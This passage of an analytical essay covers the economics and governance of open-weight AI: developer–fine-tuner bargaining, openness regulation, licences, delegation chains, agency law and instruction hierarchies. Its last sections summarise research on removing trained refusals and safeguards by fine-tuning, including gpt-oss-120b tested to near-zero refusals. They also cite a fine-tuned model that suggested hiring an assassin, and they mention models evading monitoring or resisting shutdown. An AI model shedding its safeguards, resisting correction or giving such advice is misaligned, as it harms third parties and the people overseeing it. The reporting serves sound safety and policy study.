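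These numbers depend on the assumed cost functions. The least realistic assumption is that the specialist can build a model as cheaply as the developer, since few fine-tuners could train a large model from scratch. If the specialist's costs are ten times as high and there is no outside reward, a free download earns the specialist only 0.025, because the developer has built nothing to download. The specialist would do best with a contract that gives the developer about 47% of the revenue, which would leave the specialist with 0.132. A fine-tuner who depends on the developer's work may therefore want a contract, even an expensive one. With the outside reward restored, a free download earns this specialist 0.125, almost as much as its best contract.

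Because one base model serves every specialist, small outside rewards from many specialists can also lead the developer to build a much better free model. If ten specialists with the original costs each generate an outside reward of 0.2 per unit, the developer builds a base of 1, compared with 0.1 for a single specialist.

### Choosing how open to be

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, since retitled *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, set out the openness game mentioned earlier. The base model already exists, and the developer chooses its openness, ω. At ω = 1 the developer publishes everything without restrictions. A value close to 0 represents a closed, hosted model, and exactly 0 means that the developer releases nothing. The developer's payoff is

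(εω + d(1 − ω))q − bω − cq(1 − ω) − penalty

Here ε is the reputational gain per unit of performance, and d is now the developer's share of revenue from the closed part of the business. Documenting the model and managing the risks of release costs bω, which is higher for a better model. Running the model costs c per unit of performance, and the specialist bears more of this cost as openness increases. The penalty applies only below the regulator's threshold. The specialist pays (q − b)²/ω to improve the model, so improvement also becomes cheaper as openness increases.

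Without regulation, the developer opens the model completely if bargaining would leave it no revenue from keeping the model closed. It tends to keep a strong model closed, because a strong model sells well without a specialist's improvements. It may partly open a weak model even when bargaining would give it most of the revenue, because the specialist's improvements are then worth more than the revenue the developer gives up.

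Suppose the developer can only open a model fully or keep it closed, with ε = 0.2, d = 0.5 and no running costs. It then earns 0.1 − 0.8b from an open model and 0.5b from a closed one, so opening is better only if b is below about 0.08. Much of this result comes from the assumption that release costs rise one for one with performance. If release cost nothing, the cut-off would be 0.33, and the developer would open many more models but still keep strong ones closed.

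A regulator can use the penalty to push the developer over the threshold, θ. Qiu and colleagues put the smallest penalty that works at

θ[(d − ε − c)q + b]

so a stricter threshold requires a larger penalty, and a stronger model usually does too. The formula treats final performance as fixed, although openness itself raises it, and this makes a big difference for weak models. In the paper's own example, a model with b = 0.1 faces a threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05. The formula gives a minimum penalty of about 0.195, yet the developer complies at 0.05. Working from the payoffs directly, any penalty above about 0.035 would be enough.

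Both firms gain from the rule in that example. The model stays closed without it. The rule raises final performance from 0.10 to 0.27, the developer's earnings from about 0.048 to 0.058, and the specialist's from about 0.048 to 0.109. The developer doesn't choose this level of openness on its own because the firms bargain over revenue before it decides. They agree on a developer's share of 53% without the rule and 97% with it, although the 97% applies only to the closed part.

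If the developer of a strong model obeys the rule, the rule mainly moves money from the developer to the specialist, though it still encourages the specialist to improve the product. If the penalty is too small relative to the threshold, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed, which leaves both firms worse off. If the threshold and penalty are both very high, the developer may withdraw the model.

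### Strong open models in 2026

Qiu and colleagues compare their prediction with release data that end in December 2024. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the best open model in their table is DeepSeek V3, which came out that month and scored 0.872. The best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had scored 0.873 six months earlier.

The strongest models are still closed. On the index that Raschka used, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 in early December 2026, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337 and Amazon's Ergo with 323. In a ranking in Mozilla's report, the top four models on 1 September were closed and the next four were open.

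The theory explains such a ranking by absolute performance, which fits the evidence less well. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). Raschka puts that model 95 days behind the closed frontier on release. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, so it outscored every closed model that was more than 64 days old. If developers closed their models above some fixed level of performance, they would have stopped publishing weights long before this, so any cut-off must be rising with the frontier.

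Competition between developers, which the theory leaves out, is a plausible reason. A firm whose model is slightly behind the best can't charge what the leader charges, so it gives up less revenue by publishing its weights. This would explain why Moonshot publishes its best model while OpenAI publishes the gpt-oss models but keeps its flagships closed.

Other firms are harder to classify. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) notes that Meta released its Llama weights widely but introduced Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights. By December, Muse Spark also had an open version. Alibaba instead varies the licence on its Qwen models. *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that the small Qwen3.8-27B has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence while the flagship Qwen3.8-Max has commercial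 restrictions. This fits the idea that openness is a scale and that stronger models are less open.

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, try to measure what developers gain from openness. They studied 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025, and counted how many developers on Hugging Face built on each one. Greater openness went with more adoption for most models, but the association weakened as quality rose and turned negative above a quality score of about 0.43. The median model scored 0.17.

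They estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. On their account, the rest of the return comes later, as people who build on a model produce fine-tuning methods, bug reports and data that help its owner make a better successor. An extra hundred downstream developers was associated with a rise of about 0.05 in the next model's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1.

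This suggests what the outside reward might consist of, but it is weak evidence about why firms publish weights. Every model in the sample already had public weights, so the differences in openness come from licences, data and documentation. Jamison and Yu also had no direct measure of the cost of openness. They assumed a value for the short-run benefit of each adopter, inferred the costs from firms' choices, and then estimated the benefits that would make those choices worthwhile. If some firms were open for reasons other than profit, or misjudged the returns, the method would count this as long-run value.

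### Who decides what the contract leaves open

No contract covers everything that might happen. A hospital and a developer may agree on a price and a level of service but not on what to do if a new law requires changes to the model. In the theory that the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed in the 1980s and 1990, the owner of an asset has the residual control rights, which are the rights to decide how to use the asset in any situation the contract doesn't cover.

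Ownership matters in this theory because it affects who is willing to invest. Someone who spends money improving an asset that belongs to another firm risks a hold-up, in which the owner waits until the money is spent and then demands better terms. Owning the asset removes that risk for the owner but weakens the other party's incentive to invest. The theory therefore favours giving ownership to the party whose investment matters most.

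With a hosted model, the developer has the residual control rights, even over a version that a customer has paid to fine-tune through the developer's service. After release, each holder has those rights over its own copy, while the developer still controls its service, training data, tools, brand and next model. Unlike a factory machine, which only one firm can hold at a time, weights can be copied, so release gives control to everyone who wants it and the developer keeps its own copy. This protects every fine-tuner's investment from the developer, but the developer can no longer withhold the model from those who don't pay.

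In the quadratic example, suppose the developer has built a base of 0.25, expecting half the revenue, and the specialist then gets the weights without signing anything. The specialist adds 0.5, sells a product worth 0.75 and earns 0.5, while the developer loses the 0.0625 it spent. Because the specialist can now earn 0.5 without a deal, rather than nothing as in the original game, it will pay the developer only for something that didn't come with the weights, such as technical support or early access to the next model.

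A licence can restore part of the developer's bargaining position by reserving some rights. 虎嗅网's article describes Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, which lets anyone download and modify the model and sell services based on it. But a company that offers models to others as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its total revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million over any twelve consecutive months. Companies that use K3 only internally are exempt. Because the threshold applies to total revenue, not just revenue from K3, a large cloud company may need an agreement from the day it starts offering K3, while a start-up that earns $19 million entirely from selling access to models doesn't need one.

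In August 2026 Moonshot was negotiating revenue-sharing agreements with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to a Reuters report carried in Slashdot's *China's Moonshot In Talks With Microsoft, Amazon, Google Over K3 Revenue Sharing* (2026). It wanted up to 30% of their revenue from K3. 华尔街见闻's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* adds that some smaller cloud companies had already signed similar agreements. Moonshot and the three large companies hadn't settled how to count the revenue, what usage data Moonshot would receive or how to audit sales. A developer that ran the model itself would already have this information.

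So for large hosts d is no longer zero, though the money may still be small. 虎嗅网 points out that SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of model access, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025, well below the thresholds in these licences. The licences also work only with companies that are visible and have something to lose. A fine-tuner working in private can ignore them with little risk, and under K3's terms most fine-tuners don't owe anything.

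### Release as a promise about prices

Giving up control can also benefit the developer. Once a hospital has built its records system around a hosted model, the developer can raise the price, and the hospital may pay rather than start again. A hospital that foresees this may never adopt the model, which loses the developer a customer. *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) shows that when customers face large set-up costs, a monopolist with a new product can earn more by committing itself to later competition, which it can do by licensing a second supplier. If set-up costs are small, it can typically earn as much without the commitment.

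An invented example shows why the size of the set-up cost matters. A service is worth 10 a year to a customer for two years and costs 2 a year to provide. Suppose setting it up costs the customer 6. If the developer is the only supplier, the customer expects to be charged the full 10 in year two, so it will pay no more than 4 in year one. The developer makes a profit of 2 and then 8, or 10 in total. If other hosts can offer the same model in year two, competition brings the price down to 2. The customer then expects to keep 8 in year two and will pay up to 12 in year one, so the developer again makes a profit of 10.

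Now suppose set-up costs 14. A sole supplier would have to pay the customer 4 to adopt the service in year one. If it can't do that, perhaps because people would take the money without adopting, it sells nothing. With competition in year two, the customer will pay up to 4 in year one and the developer makes 2.

Open weights work well as a second source because another host can run exactly the same model. Customers who switch hosts keep most of their set-up work, which they might have to repeat if they moved to a different model. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) compares choosing open weights to owning rather than renting, and warns against depending on a single provider that can change the terms. Its author works for Reflection, a company that signed the open-weights letter, but the shutdown of Claude models in June 2026 showed that the risk is real.

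Choosing when to publish the weights is difficult. In the example, the developer earns its profit in year one, before other hosts arrive. If it publishes the weights on the first day, customers don't have to rely on a promise, but competitors can undercut it immediately, so it needs some other advantage as a host to make any money. If it promises to publish them a year later, it can earn the first year's profit, but customers have to trust the promise.

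Release doesn't stop a developer from raising its own prices. According to 虎嗅网, DeepSeek kept V4-Pro under the permissive MIT licence while raising its own peak-hour price by 350%. Customers who objected could use another host or run the model themselves, but only if they could afford to. For Kimi K3, 华尔街见闻 found at least ten providers in August. Most charged about the same as Moonshot, though some, including DigitalOcean, charged slightly less. It found no evidence that Moonshot had set a common price.

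A royalty on hosts need not weaken the commitment if customers know the rate in advance. A host with costs of 2 that owes 30% of its revenue must charge at least 2.86, still far below 10. K3's licence is a weaker commitment because its revenue threshold only triggers a negotiation and doesn't fix the rate. A licence for one model also doesn't restrict the terms the developer can choose for the next.

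Xu and colleagues describe publication as a credible commitment in a different sense. In their theory, a developer can't become less open later because it can't withdraw what it has disclosed. But this rule doesn't affect their main results, since the developer would choose to be fully open in the second period anyway. The gain Farrell and Gallini identify depends on customers who think ahead, whereas customers in this theory look only at current profits, so they wouldn't pay more now for protection against a higher price later.

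Xu and colleagues add that openness can help a customer move to a different developer's model by making public some of the knowledge and tools needed to adapt it. Experience with the first model makes moving less attractive. In their theory, the developer charges for access even when the model is fully open, so it chooses a fee and a level of openness together. The table uses the values from one of their illustrations, where openness runs from 0 to 1.5 and the fee is either 0.5 or 2.5.

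| Value of experience with the model | Developer's best fee | Best openness | Customer's later choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.10) | 2.5 | 1.5 | Switches to the rival |
| Medium (0.20) | 2.5 | 0.33 | Stays |
| High (0.25) | 0.5 | 1.29 | Stays |

When experience is worth little, the developer charges a high fee and doesn't try to keep the customer. When it is worth a moderate amount, the developer restricts openness to make leaving harder. When it is worth a lot, the developer charges little so that the customer uses the model heavily and becomes attached to it. If this last developer were forced to be fully open, it couldn't keep the customer and would charge the high fee instead. The customer's initial investment in adapting the model would then fall from 5.1 to 3.1, though its later investment would rise. Openness lets customers leave, but its effect on the price they pay depends on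 what the developer expects to earn if they stay.

### Promising to maintain the model

A developer can't install fixes on other people's copies of a model, so it can't promise the people who hold them three years of maintenance, as it could with customers of a hosted model. It also has less reason to keep working on an old model if users pay the developer nothing. Jamison and Yu note that integration, debugging and upkeep become the job of the companies that build on an open model.

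In the example with a set-up cost of 14, the developer's gain from commitment was 2. Suppose that without maintenance the service is worth only 8 in year two instead of 10. The customer will then pay 2 in year one, which covers the developer's costs and leaves no profit. If the loss of value is any greater, the developer would lose money selling the service this way, even though customers no longer fear a price rise. If customers can maintain the model themselves for less than 2, some of the gain remains.

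Customers will differ in whether they gain more from holding the weights or from having a supplier maintain the model. A firm that uses a model to sort invoices may want it to stay as it is, and loses little when the developer stops issuing updates. A bank whose model reads messages from strangers needs someone to respond to new attacks, and may prefer a supplier that can change the model quickly. The bank could also download the weights and pay a host to maintain the model, then move to another host if the price rises. This gives it much of the protection of release along with a promise of maintenance, provided the host knows how to repair a model that someone else trained.

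## Delegation from regulator to developer to user to model

In common agency theory, several principals try to influence the same agent. Many legal and policy analyses instead arrange the principals in a chain. A public authority regulates the developer firm, the firm lets a business build a product on its model, the business gives end users access to the product, and the users tell the model what to do. Each party relies on the next to carry out its wishes.

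### What each link relies on

A party in the chain can influence the next one by finding out what it does, telling it what to do, punishing it or replacing it.

| Link | Information | Instruction | Sanction | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public authority to developer firm | Test results and incident reports | Laws and orders | Fines | Closing the service, so that users move to another firm |
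| Developer firm to deploying business | Records of requests | Terms of use | Suspending the account | Serving other businesses |
| Deploying business to end user | Records of conversations | The product's rules | Closing the account | Serving other users |
| End user to model | Answers and any log of actions | Prompts | None that works on the model itself | Switching to another model |

The chain describes who sets limits for whom, and money often flows the other way. A traveller who pays for a travel company's booking assistant is the company's principal in the economic sense, but the company decides what the assistant will do for travellers.

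The link between user and model is the weakest. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt lists three ways to enforce an agent's duties: ending the relationship, legal penalties, and informal sanctions such as damage to the agent's reputation. Fines and a bad reputation don't deter a model that values neither money nor reputation. Training a model to value money would give it a conflict of interest with its user, and training it to value its freedom might lead it to resist shutdown. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, which incentives don't fix.

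Users therefore depend on the parties above them. If a booking assistant keeps choosing flights with impossible connections, travellers complain to the travel company, the company complains to the developer firm, and the firm retrains the model. After an open-weight release, complaints go no further than whoever runs the copy. A travel company that has downloaded the model and can retrain it will fix the fault itself, so its customers still get a fix without the developer firm's involvement. A company that lacks the skill to retrain the model can rewrite the system prompt, hire someone to fine-tune the model or switch to another one, though the law may not require it to do so.

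### Agency law as a guide to what can go wrong

Most lawyers agree that software can't be an agent in the legal sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American common law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, though Kolt points out that it limits this claim to the present. Kolt uses agency law to analyse AI agents without claiming that it binds them. So do Deven Desai, a law professor, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, in *AI Agents and the Law* and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. The later article treats agency law as a "specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet". Kolt, Desai and Riedl all treat the model as the agent.

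Suppose a user tells a model to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, without saying which site to use, which customers to target or which sales methods are acceptable. Agency law expects a human agent to fill such gaps by working out what the principal would reasonably want. *AI Agents and the Law* gives a smaller example, in which someone asks an agent to send a document overnight for at most $100. An agent who chooses a $95 courier over the $75 postal service, because the post has been unreliable lately, has probably acted within their implied authority. An agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50. A model can't reimburse the user, so the user depends on the judgement it learned in training, which a fine-tuner can change once the weights are released.

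Loyalty is harder for a user to check. In another of the paper's examples, a user wants an item for less than $500. The model finds it at $425 and $450 and buys the more expensive one because the company that deploys the model has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Open-weight release changes who can create this kind of conflict of interest. The developer firm can't make new deals about a copy it doesn't run, but a host can, and the host's customers may never see the instructions it gives the model. Users who run their own copy avoid a host's deals, though someone may have trained a preference into the weights.

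Agency law also requires a human agent to tell the principal about facts that matter to the job. Kolt finds this duty hard to apply to a model because researchers can't yet reliably establish what a model knows. Desai and Riedl are more concerned with disclosure to the other party in a transaction, since a seller wants to know for whom an agent is buying. If a hosted model places the order, the company that runs it usually has an account in the buyer's name. There may be no such account if the order comes from a private copy, so the seller has to ask for identification itself.

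Under the *Restatement*, an agent may appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it can't reach the principal. The agent remains responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. Kolt asks how such rules would apply to AI agents that create or recruit others, and whether the subagent should report only to the agent that appointed it or also to the human user. With open weights, a hosted model might pass part of a task to a derivative model on a stranger's server. The developer firm can stop the hosted model from delegating this way, but it can't correct the derivative model.

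### Which remedies still need the developer firm

Kolt's proposals for making AI agents more visible are the ones that open-weight release weakens most. They include identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved in an activity, live surveillance of agents, and logs of what they do. Whoever runs the model has to operate these tools. A developer firm can do so for every user of its hosted model, but someone running their own copy can leave them out. Kolt also favours giving outside auditors more access to models. Release makes this easier in one respect, because anyone can examine published weights without permission. Auditors still need the firm's help to see the training data, and if they find a fault, the firm can't remove it from existing copies.

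He also argues that AI agents should serve interests beyond those of their immediate users. A developer firm can train a model to do this before it publishes the weights, but if a fine-tuner then undoes the training, the firm can't restore it.

Liability depends much less on continuing control. Kolt would allocate it according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. The developer firm could have kept the weights private, and it may well have the money to compensate victims. A fine-tuner who removes a safeguard could also have prevented the harm, but may have no money to pay compensation. Kolt rejects responsibility for harm as the main test, and quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that because agency law ties liability to control, operators could escape liability by failing to control their programs. Such a rule would reward developers for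 publishing weights, because doing so gives up so much of their control.

Desai and Riedl rely partly on application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program makes requests of another. A pizza company can set up its API to reject an order for a thousand pizzas, whichever model sent it and whoever runs that model. This remedy doesn't need the developer firm, but it covers only harms that pass through a service whose owner has set sensible limits. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* also recommends explanations that help a user prevent or correct a model's mistakes. A downloaded model can supply these too, if the holder's software is set up to request them.

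The other main remedy in *AI Agents and the Law* is alignment training, which makes a model more helpful, honest and harmless, and which the paper would extend to cover loyalty and disclosure. *AI Agents and the Law* acknowledges that malicious users with the hardware and skill can avoid this remedy by running a base model, which has not yet had the training. If the finished model's weights are released, they can also try to remove the aligned behaviour by fine-tuning. Alignment training therefore works best against accidents, where the user doesn't want to remove it.

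### Training as an incomplete contract

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares the reward that a developer uses in training to an incomplete contract, with the developer firm as principal and the model as agent. The firm can't anticipate every request, so the contract leaves some situations open. In those situations the model does whatever its training happens to lead to, and Hadfield and Koh observe that nobody can be sure what it is optimising.

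Designers may also leave out something they care about. Kolt gives the example of a model that runs an online business and profits by dubious methods, because profit is easier to measure than ethical conduct.

With a hosted model, the developer firm can settle these open cases as they come up, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o flattered its users. The firm has this right to correct the model because nobody else holds the weights, not because a contract with the model grants it. It can therefore launch a model before it knows how the model will behave in every case. After an open-weight release, each holder of the weights has the right to correct its own copy.

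A hypothetical example shows how much the right to correct a model can reduce harm. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of a hidden fault that causes one unit of harm each month it lasts, and people use the model for twelve months. If the firm hosts the model and repairs the fault after one month, the expected harm is 0.2 units. If people run downloaded copies and nobody repairs them, the expected harm is 2.4 units. If the firm publishes a repair after one month and half the people with copies install it, the expected harm is 1.3 units.

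Testing before launch is therefore worth more for an open-weight model. Tests that halve the chance of a fault prevent expected harm of 0.1 when the model is hosted and 1.2 when nobody repairs the copies. A firm that had to pay for all the harm would spend up to twelve times as much on those tests before releasing the weights, but a firm that pays for none of it has no reason to spend more unless its reputation is at stake. Kolt quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who argued similarly in 1960 that if people can't interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better be quite sure that they have given it the purpose they really want.

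A firm that can change a model can also do harm by changing it, as OpenAI did when it updated GPT-4o. The calculation above assumes that the firm finds the right fault and repairs it without causing another.

Holders can correct the model themselves, but their training is incomplete in the same way. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. The model then suggested that a user having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin, which it hadn't done before. A company that fine-tunes a model for one task may likewise change its behaviour elsewhere, and it may know less than the original developer about where to look for such changes.

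One partial solution is to train models to ask when an instruction is unclear. Kolt describes work on models that are uncertain about their principals' goals and therefore more likely to seek clarification. A downloaded copy may still ask, but its questions go to the user or the holder, and the developer firm no longer has a say in the answers.

### Ranking the instructions

A developer firm can also prepare for unforeseen cases by telling the model whose instructions take priority. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) explains that broad goals can't dictate what to do in complex cases where they conflict, so the model should obey the deploying business and the user except in certain categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) describes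 levels of authority. Rules at the top levels, root and system, take precedence over requests from the deploying business or the user.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new version groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It keeps a chain of command. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. OpenAI uses "developers" to mean people who build products on its models, so they correspond to the deploying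 business in the chain, and OpenAI is the developer firm.

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI's models should behave, but KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI admits the models it runs don't yet fully do so. OpenAI can keep training its hosted models to close the gap, but copies of gpt-oss-120b that people downloaded in 2025 follow the ranking of instructions no better than OpenAI had trained them to by then.

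### One request, three copies

Suppose a travel company offers a booking assistant and instructs it to list partner hotels first. A traveller asks it for the cheapest room in Lisbon. She also asks it to write a fake email from her bank claiming a refund from a hotel. The developer firm's rules forbid the assistant to help with fraud or to lie to users about prices.

| Rank | Hosted by the developer firm | Downloaded by the travel company | Downloaded by the traveller |
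|---|---|---|---|
| Top-level rules | Developer firm | Travel company, which may keep or change the developer's rules | Traveller, who may keep or change the developer's rules |
| Instructions for the product | Travel company | Travel company | Traveller |
| Requests | Traveller | Traveller | Traveller |

If the hosted model follows the ranking, it lists the partner hotels first but doesn't pretend they are the cheapest, and it refuses to write the email. If it writes the email anyway, the developer firm may notice and can retrain the model. The firm can also suspend the travel company's account if the company has encouraged such requests.

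The travel company's downloaded copy may well give the same answers at first, because it was trained to follow the ranking. But the company now holds the top rank as well as the one below. It can fine-tune the model to call the partner hotels the cheapest, and the developer firm won't find out from its own records. The ranking had protected the traveller from the company, and the bank and the hotel from the traveller. The traveller now depends on the company's honesty, or on a public authority that can catch it lying.

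On her own computer, the traveller can drop the instruction about partner hotels and get an honest list of prices. If the model still refuses to write the email, she can try to train the refusal away or look for a derivative model without it. She has gained protection from the travel company, but the bank and the hotel have lost some of their protection from her. So whether release makes someone safer depends partly on whether they use the copy or are a third party, and on who holds it.

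The Spec's rules on human oversight also have a different effect in a downloaded copy. KIberblick reports that, under the October version, the model should remain correctable and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. This behaviour supports OpenAI's control when the model runs on OpenAI's servers, but in a downloaded copy it would support the holder's control, even if the holder wants to remove OpenAI's other rules.

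### Whether the holder is the only principal

Open-weight release removes the developer firm from the chain of delegation and lets the holder give the model any instruction or retrain it. Someone who runs a model at home for private use is then nearly its only principal. Many holders aren't in that position, so release doesn't solve the problem of multiple principals for them.

A hospital that downloads a model is a single holder, but its staff have different interests. Doctors may want full answers, lawyers may want warnings, and managers may want short answers that cost less to produce. If one department sets the model's behaviour for everyone, that department becomes a common agent on a small scale.

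Release can make some conflicts between principals easier to settle because fewer people are involved, as long as those in conflict all have a say in what the holder does. The *Restatement* allows several people, whom it calls coprincipals, to appoint one agent for the same matter, and one way to handle their conflicts is to get everyone's consent. Kolt's objection that millions of principals can't all consent doesn't apply to five partners in a medical practice, who could agree on a system prompt. If they can't agree, they can run two copies with different instructions, which users of a single hosted default can't always do.

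The holder of a copy of an open-weight model is often not the person using it. A traveller who uses a travel company's copy can't inspect the weights or read the system prompt, and the company's interests differ from hers. A parent who sets up a model for a child, or an employer who provides one for staff, is also a holder in this position. For these users, the holder has taken the developer firm's place in the chain of delegation, and the questions about loyalty and disclosure now apply to the holder.

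A model may refuse some requests even when the same person is both holder and user. A security researcher might ask a private copy to analyse an old computer virus and be refused because of a trained-in default. The developer firm may have chosen that default under pressure from a regulator or large customers, so those principals still affect what the researcher gets. But they can no longer adjust it or make an exception, as the firm could have done for a customer with a good reason. The researcher must accept the refusal, try to remove it or find another model. A derivative model may also contain defaults from each fine-tuner who worked on it, and its holder may not know who chose which. How much these defaults constrain a holder depends on how well they survive further training.

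Conflicts with other people would remain even if the holder were the only principal. Kolt warns that a model loyal to one user alone may harm third parties and encourage malicious users. In the Lisbon example, the bank has the same interest in preventing the fraudulent email wherever the model runs. It could ask the developer firm to act if the model were hosted, but with a private copy it has to rely on its own defences, the hotel's caution or the police.

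## Experiments on which of the developer's choices survive further training

Once a model's weights are public, the developer firm affects a copy only through choices it made before release. The firm chose the model's training text and trained the model to refuse some requests. It also gave the model opinions and habits, often without meaning to. The firm's remaining influence depends on how much further training is needed to undo each choice.

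Researchers take a model with a known property, train it on a fixed amount of new data, as a holder of the weights might, and test for the property again. Further training easily removes refusals, and one ordinary kind of fine-tuning can often reset a model's opinions too. Knowledge that the model never acquired can take a lot of resources to add. People who conclude that a model's deeper leanings survive further training are often grouping its opinions with this missing knowledge.

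### Refusals

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's pre-release test of gpt-oss-120b in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, strong training tools and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

Further training produced a version that refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. The released model had scored zero on a set of long written questions about biological threats because it always refused to answer. After training to comply and to do better at biology, it scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. The original score was therefore due in large part to trained refusal rather than a lack of ability.

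Attempts to make safeguards harder to remove have had little success. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training could consistently undo the existing techniques within several hundred steps or fewer. In each step, the weights are adjusted once after the model processes a small batch of text.

Holders can also remove safeguards by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can weaken them. Circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, soon became ineffective when O'Brien and colleagues trained on ordinary encyclopedia text. A company that adapts a model to sort invoices could therefore lose a safeguard it wanted to keep.

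Refusals still affect what people get from an unmodified copy. In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, a report on its tests of a Chinese open-weight model. The center's staff downloaded the weights and ran them on their own servers, so no filter on Z.ai's service could affect the answers. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working exploit for a software flaw.

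GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. CAISI tested the American models with their providers' filters on, so the comparison doesn't isolate the models' trained-in defaults. CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because anyone who has the weights can also remove the refusals.

### How much capability a fine-tuner can add

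A fine-tuner who has removed the refusals is still limited by what the model can do. Wallace and colleagues tried to raise gpt-oss-120b's ability in biology and hacking with specialist data and extra training. They compared the result with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold for dangerous capability.

In biology, the tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. On four tests that OpenAI ran with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web search. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

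In hacking, the extra training made hardly any difference. No model got through the simulated computer networks without hints, and other ways of improving gpt-oss's performance added at most four percentage points. The released model had never refused these tests, so the training had no blocked ability to uncover. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in such skills, and practice at hacking puzzles did little to improve them.

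OpenAI's original training had thus limited the model's capabilities in a way that a well-funded fine-tuner couldn't easily overcome. But that model dates from 2025. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, so a fine-tuner in 2026 can start from a stronger model.

The comparison with other open models is less reliable because Wallace and colleagues didn't give those models the same extra training. They therefore probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to the abilities already available. They also warn against judging each release only by what it adds. Ten releases might each add a little and together cross a dangerous threshold.

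### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

A developer can try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with weapons-related biology in several models. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and was trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

The team trained one model on the full collection of text. For the others, it first removed documents that contained two or more terms from a list of suspect words. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a second, small model to restore harmless documents in the final stage. Even with this check, filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

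The team tested the models on public multiple-choice questions about related biology that isn't itself dangerous. It first had to repair the test, because always picking the longest of the four answers would have earned a score of 46%. The filtered models scored substantially lower than the unfiltered one on the repaired questions and about the same on unrelated subjects.

The team then trained the models on the kind of scientific text it had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the filtered knowledge. The team also tried teaching the model false biology, but this didn't convincingly add to the protection.

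O'Brien and colleagues don't think 10,000 training steps is very many. A run took about 17 hours on two chips, and someone equipped to do a hundred steps could probably do thousands. They expect suitable text to be harder to get than computing power. The questions and datasets they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help to assemble truly dangerous material. Filtering is therefore likely to hold back an amateur for longer than a state laboratory that already has such material.

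Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The team wrote 1,000 biology questions from summaries of scientific papers. The filtered models answered well when they were given the summary with the question. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. However, no defence the team tested withstood further training combined with supplied text.

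### Why filtering seemed to fail at OpenAI

A finding about OpenAI's gpt-oss appears to contradict these results. The company had cut several biology datasets by about half before pretraining gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained on the uncut datasets. They expected o4-mini to be better at biology, but it wasn't.

Casper and colleagues examined this conflict along with other studies of filtering. They conclude that removing text on a whole field of science can create a durable safeguard, but removing text on a narrow topic or a simple tendency such as rudeness does not. They add that developers seldom publish how they filtered or how much, which makes exact comparisons difficult.

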